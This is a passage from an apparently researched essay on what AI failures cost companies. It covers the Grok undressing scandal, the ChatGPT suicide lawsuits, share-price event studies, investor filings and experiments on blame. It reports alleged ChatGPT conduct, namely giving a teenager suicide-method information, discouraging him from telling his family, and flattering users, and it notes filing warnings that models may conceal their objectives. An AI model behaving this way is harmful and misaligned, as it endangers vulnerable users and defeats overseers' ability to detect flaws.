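The second Grok scandal did more harm, and it came from a feature that worked much as its users wanted. On 29 December 2025, X's users got a tool for altering photographs of real people. They could ask Grok to remove someone's clothes or put them in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly. Musk at first joined in, reposting pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days*. Much of the harm fell on third parties, because most of the people pictured had not asked for the images and could not prevent them by avoiding Grok.

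The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The group drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok generated in that period, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. It used AI to help classify the sample and counted 12,995 sexualised images, or 65 percent, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. It then applied that share to the total.

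With a sample of 20,000 images, sampling error would change the main figure of 65 percent by less than one percentage point in either direction, or about 30,000 images out of 3 million. The estimate for children is less exact because it rests on roughly 100 images in the sample. Sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

Classification is a larger source of doubt. CCDH's definition of a sexualised image included people in swimwear or underwear as well as sexual poses, and software cannot reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old. Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok’s Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* reports that CCDH also did not assess whether the people shown had consented. The 3 million images therefore include an unknown number made by adults who asked Grok to edit their own holiday photographs.

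A separate count gives the estimate some support. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and that by a conservative estimate at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. CCDH's higher share also includes images of men and children. Even if half of the women had consented, which seems very unlikely, about 900,000 images would have been made without consent.

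xAI took longer to restrict the pictures than it had taken to stop the antisemitic posts. It limited the tool to paying users on 9 January and added technical barriers to undressing people on 14 January, according to an Independent story carried by Newswav. The first step reduced the number of users but left the harmful function on sale. Engadget noted that the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed real people after the second.

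Several countries banned Grok, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Indonesia and Malaysia were among the first to block it. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one later that month. Officials responded much more strongly than they had to the antisemitic posts, probably because many countries already had laws about intimate images and child protection.

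Whether Grok lost users or revenue is unclear. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, which makes any separate effect on Grok harder to see. OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content*, a summary written by AI, reports that SpaceX's share-offering filing disclosed more than $500 million reserved for possible litigation losses. Even if the whole reserve were for claims over Grok's pictures, it would not measure the reputational penalty, which is the loss that remains after legal costs. That penalty would include the loss of users who left X in disgust, but not settlements with women whom Grok had undressed in pictures.

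### ChatGPT and people in crisis

On 26 August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT after his death. They allege that Adam began by asking ChatGPT for help with homework, and that it later gave him information about methods of suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

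Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems classed 377 messages as self-harm content. The first two figures do not show who was to blame, because a chatbot also mentions suicide when it urges someone to call a helpline. The third is more awkward for OpenAI because, if the parents are right, the company's software detected the danger hundreds of times and the conversations continued.

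OpenAI denies responsibility. It argued in its court answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown signs of risk for several years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a Claims Journal report of the same title (2025), the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI had blamed Adam for breaking its terms of use when he had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Both accounts may be accurate, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend a helpline and still do harm in other messages.

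On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI conceded in a blog post that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows (quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*). ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after 300 messages a new warning sign is a small part of a long text whose tone is already set. Microsoft had described a milder form of the same weakness in Bing two and a half years earlier.

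More suits soon followed, and in February 2026 the Superior Court of California coordinated 12 cases under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI supported the move, while Adam's father opposed it. The court's order also paused the cases until a judge was assigned to coordinate them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the first eight. Five concern deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two concern minors, so parental controls would not have covered most of them.

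The plaintiffs ask the court to judge how thousands of flattering answers from ChatGPT affected one person. Their lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to make people dependent on it, citing its memory for intimate details, its imitation of human empathy, its constant availability and its tendency to agree with users. OpenAI had already withdrawn one update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users too much.

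In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of the plaintiffs, announced more suits, over the death of a 15-year-old and over two people who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general also sued that month, following Florida in June. The private cases in California were still open then, so the claims that ChatGPT caused deaths remain allegations.

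The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. According to Bernard and Hendrix, they cite as evidence the company's original non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to spend more computing power on safety research, and the age rating of its app. OpenAI's reputation for caution once helped it win trust, but the attorneys general now use that reputation against the company, arguing that parents relied on it.

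OpenAI has changed ChatGPT several times since the first suit. In 2025 it announced parental controls and alerts for parents. In May 2026 it described a system that writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, so that ChatGPT can recognise a danger that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50 percent improvement in safe responses to suicide and self-harm within long conversations, and a 16 percent improvement where the user might harm someone else. The company did not give the starting rates, so the 50 percent improvement could be a rise from 60 to 90 percent, or a rise from 20 to 30 percent that would leave ChatGPT failing in most of the hard cases OpenAI tested.

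Any loss of customers is hard to detect. OpenAI's revenue for 2026 is about $50 billion, several times what it was the year before. Revenue might have grown faster without the lawsuits, but there is no way to check. Most subscribers use ChatGPT for writing or practical advice and may see no connection between these deaths and their own use.

### Comparing the causes

| Case | Main cause | Who exposed it | First major response |
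|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Hostile users | Anyone reading Twitter | Switched off within 24 hours |
| Galactica, 2022 | Invented facts | Scientists | Demonstration withdrawn after 3 days |
| Bing, 2023 | Long conversations | Early users and journalists | Conversations capped after 10 days |
| Gemini, 2024 | Tuning | Users sharing pictures | Images of people paused after about 3 weeks |
| Grok's posts, 2025 | Instructions | Anyone reading X | Text replies stopped the same day |
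| Grok's pictures, 2025–26 | Deliberately loose design | Anyone reading X | Restricted to paying users after 11 days |
| ChatGPT, from 2025 | Long conversations and agreeable design, as alleged | Bereaved families | Changes announced over 4 months after Adam Raine's death |

Companies' response times matched how visible a failure was much more closely than how harmful it was. Tay insulted strangers in public, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day. Adam Raine's conversations were private, and the public learned of them only because his parents looked for an explanation and then sued. A company that waits for public complaints will react most slowly to failures in private conversations, where people tend to discuss what matters most to them.

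The causes also need different remedies. Bad instructions are the easiest to fix because a developer can restore the previous text in minutes. Tuning takes longer because each correction can make something else worse, and Google needed six months to correct its model. Long conversations are hard to test in advance because a tester can try a thousand single questions in the time a few realistic month-long conversations would take. Microsoft dealt with the problem by limiting conversations to five turns, which also removed much of what people liked.

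More testing would not have solved the problems caused by deliberately loose design. A tester at xAI who asked Grok to put a stranger in a bikini would have seen the feature working as intended. According to the OECD's summary, xAI also offered "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes with weaker safety filters. A company that markets its model as less restricted has to decide which complaints it is prepared to accept, and its testers cannot make that decision for it.

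Hostile users are the explanation I would trust least on its own, because it blames outsiders, while most of the others here involve a choice the company made. Microsoft was right that people attacked Tay, but it had also built a bot that apparently repeated whatever they typed. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine, who was 16, broke its terms of use has the same weakness, because any product open to the public will have some users who misuse it and some who are young and in despair.

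### The failures that nobody reports

These cases all became famous, so they are a poor sample of failures in general. Journalists prefer an output that fits in a headline, comes from a well-known company and offends many people at once. A model that gives slightly worse advice to poorer users might do more harm than Tay did and never be reported. Databases of AI incidents that depend on the press share this bias. The OECD's entry on Grok, for example, comes from a monitor that builds its records from news articles, so the number of entries depends partly on what editors found interesting.

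The cases also lack a comparison group. Long conversations look dangerous in the lawsuits, which leave out the many people who have had long conversations with ChatGPT and come to no harm. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15 percent of its users, or more than a million people, had conversations in a given week that suggested suicidal thoughts or plans. Some people in a group that large would die by suicide whether or not ChatGPT existed. To find out whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of deaths, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not confide in it.

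The same problem affects judgements about companies. Small "nudify" apps had been digitally undressing women in photos for years before Grok did, with far less publicity, so loose design alone does not explain the scandal. Grok also had a famous owner, a huge audience and a public feed. Because the feed was public, CCDH could draw a random sample of everything Grok had posted, including pictures that nobody had complained about. ChatGPT's conversations are private, so only OpenAI can sample them in this way.

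## What share prices and filings to investors show

In the worked example of a release decision, the incumbent waited because a visible failure would have cost it 3,000 in future business. It would not have waited if the expected loss had been below 2,000. AI companies do not publish their own estimates of this loss. Investors make a rough estimate whenever they reprice a company's shares after bad news, and US securities law requires companies that sell shares to the public to describe the risks they see. However, a fall in share price may reflect other bad news as well as reputational damage, and lawyers write the risk descriptions partly to protect the company.

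### How an event study works

A company's share price reflects what investors think its future profits are worth today. If a failure makes investors expect fewer customers, the price should fall as soon as they hear about it. Economists measure this fall with an event study, which tries to separate the effect of the news from everything else that moved the price that day.

The researcher first picks the day on which investors learned the news. Next comes an estimate of how the share normally behaves, using perhaps 250 trading days that end some weeks before the event:

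expected return = α + β × market return

Here α is the share's average daily change when the market stands still, and β is how strongly the share follows the market. A share with a β of 1.2 tends to rise 1.2 percent when the market rises 1 percent. The researcher then subtracts the expected return from the actual one:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The cumulative abnormal return is the sum of the abnormal returns over the days around the event. Multiplying it by the company's market value before the event gives the loss in money.

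Share prices also move for no visible reason. If a share's abnormal return on an ordinary day is typically about 1.5 percent in either direction, a 1 percent fall after a scandal could easily be chance. Averaging reduces this noise in proportion to the square root of the number of unrelated events, so an average over 100 such events has a standard error of only 0.15 percent. Barnett and King needed this kind of averaging to detect effects of around 1 percent in their study of chemical accidents. A single chatbot scandal has to cause a much larger fall before anyone can distinguish it from chance.

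### Alphabet after the Bard error

Google announced its chatbot Bard on 6 February 2023 as its answer to ChatGPT. An advertisement showed a Bard response that wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. A telescope in Chile took the first such pictures in 2004. News of the mistake broke on 8 February, the day Google presented its AI plans at an event in Paris.

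The table applies the method to the shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It uses the S&P 500 index of large US companies as the market and assumes an α of zero and a β of 1.2, a plausible value for a large technology company. A full study would estimate α and β from the previous year's prices.

| Date in 2023 | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Expected for Alphabet | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
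| 7 February | +4.6% | +1.3% | +1.6% | +3.0% |
| 8 February | −7.7% | −1.1% | −1.3% | −6.4% |
| 9 February | −4.4% | −0.9% | −1.1% | −3.3% |

Alphabet was worth almost $1.4 trillion before the fall, so its abnormal return of -6.4 percent on 8 February amounts to a loss of a little under $90 billion. Newspapers usually gave the loss as $100 billion because they did not subtract the fall in the market. The 6.4 percent drop is about four times the size of ordinary daily noise, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

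The estimated loss depends more on which days are counted than on the choice of β. Adding 9 February raises it to 9.7 percent, although no new error came to light that day. Adding 7 February as well lowers it to 6.7 percent, because Alphabet's shares jumped that day, before the bad news, and part of the later fall reversed that jump.

Fear of competition is a better explanation for Google's $90 billion loss in market value than lost trust over Bard's wrong answer about a telescope. Bard had no customers yet, and few people choose a search engine for how well it answers questions about astronomy. But search advertising brought in more than half of Alphabet's revenue, and Microsoft had shown its new Bing chatbot on 7 February. The mistake and a disappointing presentation in Paris both suggested that Google was behind. Microsoft's shares fell only 0.3 percent on 8 February, about 1 percentage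 point less than expected given their β and the market's movement that day. That difference would be worth about $20 billion to Microsoft, but a 1-point move is well within the shares' normal daily variation.

About a week after Microsoft's own demonstration, an independent researcher found that Bing had invented figures in it when summarising a clothing company's accounts. That mistake was arguably worse, since people act on financial figures, yet Microsoft's shares did not fall nearly as much as Alphabet's had. Investors seem to have cared much more about which company was winning than about the errors themselves. By early April, Alphabet's shares were back above their price of 7 February.

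Still, competence is part of a company's reputation, and investors did lower their opinion of Google's. For deciding how long to test a model, the relevant loss is the part Google could have avoided by checking the advertisement. If that was the whole $90 billion, then cutting the chance of such a mistake by 1.5 percentage points, as in the worked example, was worth up to $1.35 billion. If it was a twentieth of that, the figure is about $68 million, which is still enough to pay many fact-checkers.

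A year later Alphabet's shares fell again after Gemini produced pictures of Black Nazi soldiers. Google paused the feature on Thursday, 22 February 2024, but the large fall came the following Monday, when the shares lost 4.4 percent and the S&P 500 lost 0.4 percent. A researcher who looked only at the day of the pause and the day after would miss most of the effect, but choosing Monday because the price fell then would be picking the event to fit the result. Scandals that spread gradually through social media often lack a clear starting date, so they are hard to study with this method.

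Researchers cannot use share prices to study many of the best-known failures, because OpenAI and xAI had no publicly traded shares when ChatGPT's and Grok's troubles began. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) used prediction markets instead, and estimated that Anthropic's implied value fell by about 4 percent when its third-quarter revenue became known. Such markets may be useful for studying a very large event, but with few traders they are noisier than Alphabet's share price.

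### Subtracting fines and repairs

Even a clean abnormal return includes more than damage to a reputation. Investors also mark a share down for the fines, compensation and repairs they expect the company to pay. Researchers therefore calculate the reputational penalty as what remains:

reputational penalty = total loss in market value − fines − damages − cost of repairs

Suppose a company worth 10,000 loses 4 percent, or 400, on the day a scandal breaks. It later pays 150 in fines and damages and 50 to fix the product. The remaining 200 is the reputational penalty. This calculation assumes that investors correctly predicted the later payments on the first day. If they had expected fines and damages of 300, the true reputational penalty was only 50, and the calculation overstates it by 150.

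To estimate the reputational loss from accounting fraud, researchers must also subtract the amount by which the fraud had inflated the share price. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin studied 585 US companies that regulators had pursued for misreporting their finances. For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about three more when the truth came out. They attributed 36 cents of the extra loss to legal penalties and $2.71 to lost reputation. A damaged reputation makes financing more expensive, because lenders and investors who have been deceived demand higher returns.

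Pollution produced a very different result. In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly examined violations of environmental law by listed US companies between 1980 and 2000. The companies' shares lost about as much value as the companies later paid in fines, damages and clean-up costs, so damage to reputation accounted for almost none of the loss.

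*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) compares fines with reputational losses, using penalties that British financial regulators imposed on listed companies between 2001 and 2011. The regulators normally kept a case secret until they announced the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct and the size of the fine at the same time and had little need to guess at later payments. On average, the companies lost about nine times as much in market value as they paid in fines. The losses came entirely from cases in which a company had wronged its customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, the share price did not fall, and if anything it rose slightly.

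Klein and Leffler's theory explains this pattern well. A cheated customer can stop paying the premium that makes honesty worthwhile for the firm, and other customers can see that they might be next. People who live downstream of a polluting factory were never paying that premium, so they can't withdraw it. The factory's customers may even have benefited from the pollution, if it kept prices down.

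This evidence is limited because it comes from British financial firms and American polluters, not AI companies, and the pollution cases mostly predate social media. The British study also included few third-party cases, so an average near zero could hide an occasional severe penalty. Some scandals also harm both customers and outsiders. Volkswagen rigged its diesel cars to cheat emissions tests, which deceived buyers and exposed other people to extra pollution. Its shares lost about a third of their value in two trading days in September 2015, after US regulators revealed the cheating.

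### Why wide harm may cost a company little

Many of the harms people fear most from AI models fall on third parties. The schoolteacher who lost a flat over an invented conviction was not a customer, and nor were most of the women Grok undressed in pictures. The victims of a cyberattack planned with a model's help may never have heard of the company that built it. If AI companies resemble the firms in these studies, investors will react strongly when a coding assistant deletes its customers' files and weakly when a model makes fraud against strangers easier. The second failure could easily do more harm, and courts and regulators would have to impose most of the penalty for it.

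AI companies may suffer somewhat more than polluters did, for three reasons. So many people use chat assistants that the victims of a failure are often also customers of the company responsible. A business may drop a supplier it is embarrassed to be associated with, even if the business was not harmed itself. Governments buy models as well as regulate them, so an angry minister can cancel a contract. These effects are plausible, but the Defense Department's contract with xAI, announced six days after Grok praised Hitler, suggests that they can be weak.

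The method may also understate the damage when a failure hurts the whole industry. Suppose a catastrophe makes investors mark down every AI company by 5 percent, and these companies make up 30 percent of the index. The index then falls by 1.5 percent even if no other share moves. For a company with a β of 1.2, the researcher would expect a fall of 1.8 percent and report an abnormal return of only −3.2 percent, wrongly attributing more than a third of the damage to the wider market. Excluding AI shares from the index reduces this problem, but that is difficult when so many large companies depend on AI in some way.

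A share price also cannot fully reflect a loss larger than the company's value, because it cannot fall below zero. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. In such a case, shareholders would lose their investment and other people would bear the rest of the cost.

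### Counting the companies that mention AI

A listed US company must describe the main risks to its business, called risk factors, in its annual report, Form 10-K. For *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*, the business research group The Conference Board and the data firm ESGAUGE examined the 10-Ks that S&P 500 companies had filed by 15 August 2025. They found that 72 percent of the companies disclosed a material risk from AI, up from 12 percent in 2023. Reputation was the most common concern, mentioned by 38 percent of the companies, compared with 20 percent for cybersecurity.

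Most of these companies use AI but do not develop it. Forty-five worried about how people would react if an AI project failed to deliver what they had promised, 42 about mistakes by AI tools that deal with consumers, and 24 about the mishandling of private data. The most common of these worries therefore has little to do with dangerous output. The three groups include at most 111 companies, but about 190 companies, or 38 percent of the S&P 500, gave warnings, so many of the warnings must have been about something else or too general to classify.

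The number of companies that mentioned a danger does not show how likely they thought it was or how much they expected to lose. A bank that has spent months worrying about its chatbot counts the same as a manufacturer whose lawyers copied a paragraph from a competitor. The number of health care companies reporting an AI risk rose from 5 to 47 in two years, and the number of industrial companies rose from 8 to 48. Some of that increase reflects greater use of AI, but lawyers also notice what other companies have started to disclose, and if a company leaves out a common warning, a plaintiff can easily point to that later.

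The more useful finding for a model developer is that its business customers worry about their own reputations. If 42 large companies fear embarrassment from a consumer-facing tool, a developer that sells models to such companies could lose sales after a scandal, even if the public never learns which model was involved.

### What SpaceX told investors about Grok

A company offering shares to the public for the first time files a prospectus, which in the United States is part of Form S-1. SpaceX's 2026 prospectus had to cover Grok, which the company owned by then. SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June and raised $75 billion.

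SpaceX named two of Grok's features as risks to its business. According to Gizmodo's *‘MechaHitler’ Is SpaceX’s Problem Now*, "Spicy" mode lets users generate sexual images and videos, and "Unhinged" is a combative personality for voice conversations. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the company's warning that such features could lead to regulatory action, lawsuits, damage to its reputation and "user or advertiser backlash". This confirms that SpaceX chose the looser modes deliberately and understood the risks, at least by the time its lawyers wrote the filing. It kept offering the features, presumably because it expected them to bring in more money than they would cost.

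SpaceX's warnings about harmful output partly describe events that have already happened. In its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company acknowledges regulatory investigations and lawsuits over what its AI products had produced. In an earlier version, it listed loss of access to certain markets among the possible consequences and added that this "has occurred in the past", according to Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026).

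SpaceX's reserve of more than $500 million for litigation, which some coverage linked to Grok's pictures, is weak evidence about them. As of 31 December 2025, the company had set aside $530 million for legal losses that it considered probable and could estimate. X's users had received the tool for altering photographs only two days earlier, and the first lawsuit over the pictures that SpaceX describes dates from 23 January 2026. The company did not divide the sum between cases, but it described several older ones. A court had ordered Twitter, as X was then called, to pay $172 million including interest over a video patent, and the European Commission had fined X and related parties €120 million over matters such as its blue checkmarks and advertising records. If SpaceX reserved both amounts in full, they made up more than half of the $530 million.

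By 31 March 2026 the reserve had shrunk to $399 million, although three large suits over the pictures had been filed in the meantime. SpaceX probably could not yet estimate what these suits would cost. Accounting rules let a company leave such a case out of the reserve, however large the eventual loss might be, and SpaceX wrote that it could not estimate the possible losses in its other matters. The fall does not prove that SpaceX expected to win the suits, because it may have settled or paid other claims that quarter.

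The same accounts give a rough indication of whether customers left. SpaceX's AI business, which includes X's advertising as well as Grok subscriptions, took in $818 million in the first three months of 2026, when the scandal was at its height. That was 13 percent more than a year earlier and just below the average of $825 million for the three quarters in between. Advertisers usually spend less at the start of a year than at the end, so this looks like a normal quarter. The total could still hide a small loss of advertisers or subscribers. SpaceX mentioned periods when Grok downloads and activity fell, but linked them to competitors' new models and its own update schedule. It had an interest in giving that explanation, though it could well be true.

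A company's reputation also matters among its employees. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026) reports a complaint from SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds and had already criticised SpaceX's governance. SOC objected that SpaceX had not disclosed the departure of most of xAI's co-founders between February and late March. They may have left because of the merger rather than Grok's pictures. SpaceX acknowledged losing new employees to competitors, but investors could not have learned from this that founders were among those leaving.

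### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, drew attention for its length. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before its own share offering, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). But length is a poor measure of danger. The risk factors of Quantinuum, a quantum computing company with far fewer users than either, run to 50,400 words. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

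Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. The company warned that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) could corrupt that work. It also warned that models were getting better at concealing their objectives, which might make misalignment harder to measure. This last point may be the most serious for Anthropic's reputation, because a company that sells itself on safety has the most to lose if it vouches for a model and has failed to detect a flaw in it.

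One of the reputational risks in Anthropic's prospectus arose because the company was too restrictive for an important customer, the US government. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the label in September. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. The refusal probably also improved Anthropic's reputation with people who fear military AI, so a single number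 for reputational risk would have to combine opposite reactions.

Anthropic also gave investors reasons to expect that it would not slow down alone. In Mowshowitz's reading of the document, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would pace its development of more powerful models only if the whole industry did the same. It also claimed that it would lose to its rivals unless it used its models to help build their successors. The five identical companies in the earlier example were in the same position.

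Anthropic's revenue shows why delaying a release would be expensive. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 45 percent more than in the second. Mowshowitz called this disappointing and blamed it partly on several Claude models that users disliked and on a strong competing model from OpenAI. This is an outsider's judgement, and he also mentioned claims that customers use AI less in the summer. If he is right that a few unpopular models can noticeably slow the company's growth within three months, a six-month delay for extra testing could cost it billions.

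Readers disagreed about whether Anthropic had exaggerated the danger or played it down. Nolan and Mills emphasised how extreme the warnings were. Mowshowitz thought the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as routine and, to sound like a normal business, understated how much it would sacrifice for safety. Both impressions are understandable, because a prospectus is meant to sell shares and also to protect the company from later complaints that it didn't warn investors.

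### Reading warnings that lawyers wrote

Reuters noted that disclosing risk factors helps protect companies against later lawsuits, and that listing an outcome does not necessarily mean a company expects it. A company therefore has good reason to list every danger it can think of but little reason to rank them. Warnings can also create legal risk. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (quoted in Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). The state attorneys general who sued OpenAI had used its reputation for caution against it in much the same way.

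The most informative part of a risk factor is often what it says has already happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had described the misuse of its users' data as something that might happen, when it knew that it already had. Since then, companies have known that writing "may" about a past event carries a legal risk. SpaceX's admission that it had already lost access to some markets is therefore more informative than many pages about what could go wrong.

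Changes in wording are informative too. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared successive reports by US companies and found that those that changed their text most later had lower share returns. Changes to the risk factors predicted returns especially well. Investors apparently did not notice the changes at first. SpaceX and Anthropic had no earlier annual reports to compare, but readers can check their future reports for warnings added or reworded after an incident.

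A prospectus also covers harm to outsiders only where it might cost shareholders money. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objected to this and proposed that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harm its products do to everyone else. He and Oxfam run a register of 103 AI risks, which he compared with Anthropic's prospectus. He found that Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention the loss of professional skills. The register includes the case of a Polish doctor who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm.

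The studies of reputational penalties strengthen his criticism. The legal test for disclosure is whether a reasonable investor would care, and evidence from pollution cases suggests that investors care mainly about the fine. If share prices barely react to harm to third parties, a company could describe its risks to investors honestly and still leave out most of the harm it does.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Delaware, where it is incorporated, already requires a periodic statement about how it has served those people, so Chakravorti's proposal would extend an existing duty. But some of his examples, such as a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm that wrongly flagged people, did not involve Anthropic's models. A useful statement would have to cover only harms from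 the company's own products. To find those harms, Anthropic would need to look for people like the teacher, who may not know that a model was involved.

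## How people judge a company after its AI fails

Researchers run experiments to find out whom people blame for an AI failure. They describe the same mistake to randomly assigned groups, vary one detail between groups, and compare the answers. A company's share price reacts within hours, but it combines investors' guesses about fines, rivals and customers, so it can't show blame separately.

### A person's mistake and an algorithm's

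*When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Abi, 2021) tested whether people judge a company differently when an algorithm, rather than a person, makes a mistake. In the first experiment, 403 online participants read about an investment company. When a financial manager's error had lost customers' money, readers gave the company an average rating of 3.63. When a financial algorithm had made the same error, they gave it 4.55, about half a standard deviation more favourable. Readers who heard of no error rated the company about equally whether it relied on algorithms or employees, so a general preference for algorithms does not explain the difference.

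People were also more willing to help after an algorithm's error than after a human one. Another 157 participants read about a retailer whose Covid charity appeal had offended customers by referring to a "Chinese virus". They could then give part of their 150-cent fee to the charity through the retailer. They gave 21 cents on average if an algorithm had designed the advertisement and 8 cents if managers had. In a third experiment, people offered a website more pieces of free advice after an algorithm's error (3.19 on average) than after an employee's (2.49). But the accepted manuscript gives an overall average of 2.52. Two groups of similar size would average about 2.84, so at least one of these figures is probably a misprint.

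Srinivasan and Abi think people forgive algorithms because they see less of a mind in them. When 251 participants read about a recall of 4.8 million Fiat Chrysler vehicles, they thought an algorithm was less able than employees to plan, think and tell right from wrong, and held it less responsible for the defect. This partly explained why they rated the company better when an algorithm, rather than employees, had caused the defect. This is slightly odd, because somebody at the company chose the algorithm, and participants could reasonably have blamed the company more for that.

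The advantage disappeared when the algorithm seemed more human. Four further experiments, with between 310 and 400 participants each, produced these average ratings of the company:

| Failure | Plain algorithm | More human algorithm or task | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses | 4.25 | 3.74 (the algorithm is called Charles) | 3.63 |
| Offensive posts shown on Twitter | 4.76 | 4.21 (it learns from past data) | 4.20 |
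| Unfair university rejections | 4.46 (wrong test scores) | 3.76 (low personality ratings) | 3.99 and 4.28 |
| Badly chosen clothes | 3.82 (no conversation) | 3.41 (it talks with the customer) | 3.37 and 3.48 |

In the last two rows, the two figures for a person are for the same two versions of the task. When the algorithm had a name, could learn or held a conversation, people rated the company roughly as low as they would have after a human error. When the algorithm judged applicants' personalities, they rated the company lower than if its employees had judged them.

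A chat assistant usually has all four features: it has a name, it learned from data, it converses, and people ask it for opinions. Srinivasan and Abi varied the features one at a time, so they did not test whether the effects add up, but a developer should probably not expect the public to be lenient when its chatbot fails. In Texas McCombs' *Sorry, Siri*, Srinivasan similarly warned that a company takes a risk when it gives a program a name and a personality, as Apple did with Siri and Microsoft with Tay.

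The direction of these results is more certain than their size, because several of the differences were only just statistically significant. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and people who have since spent two years talking to an assistant may see either more or less of a mind in any software.

### One failure and everyone else's models

Srinivasan and Abi measured opinions of the company that had failed. A failure can also hurt the company's competitors, as the theory of collective reputation predicts. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found in *Algorithmic Transference* that it does so more when a machine is at fault. They ran 13 experiments, mostly about government benefits, with 3,724 participants. In one, 300 people chosen to match the US population read that either an algorithm or a person had miscalculated welfare payments in Britain. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely another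 algorithm, or another person, was to get such payments wrong in Arkansas. The average rating was 4.81 for the algorithm and 4.30 for the person.

People who worked or had trained in technology made the same distinction, and in another experiment scores on a 16-question test about AI had no bearing on it. People made the distinction because they thought algorithms were all much alike. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that each state used different contractors, whose algorithms had little in common, the expected failure of the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. This also counts against the simplest objection, that people just expect machines to make more mistakes, because learning that the algorithms differed should not then have changed their expectations.

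Longoni and colleagues also compared a failing algorithm with a failing brand. After a scandal about one algorithm, 299 participants rated the danger that another algorithm would fail at 5.14. When the same scandal was attributed to a brand, they rated the danger that another brand would fail at 4.21, because they assumed that people at the first brand had made the decisions. A headline about what "an AI" did may therefore hurt other developers more than a headline about what a named company did.

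Competitors may be mistaken if they reply that their own models are different. Longoni and colleagues thought people were wrong to lump government systems together, since separate contractors build them. Chat assistants have much more in common, because many run on the same few models and developers train those models in similar ways. Someone who distrusts an assistant because a different one invented a criminal record may therefore be reasoning quite well.

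Together, the two sets of experiments make the incentives described earlier look worse. If an algorithm fails, the company responsible may lose less than it would over an employee's mistake, and its competitors may lose more.

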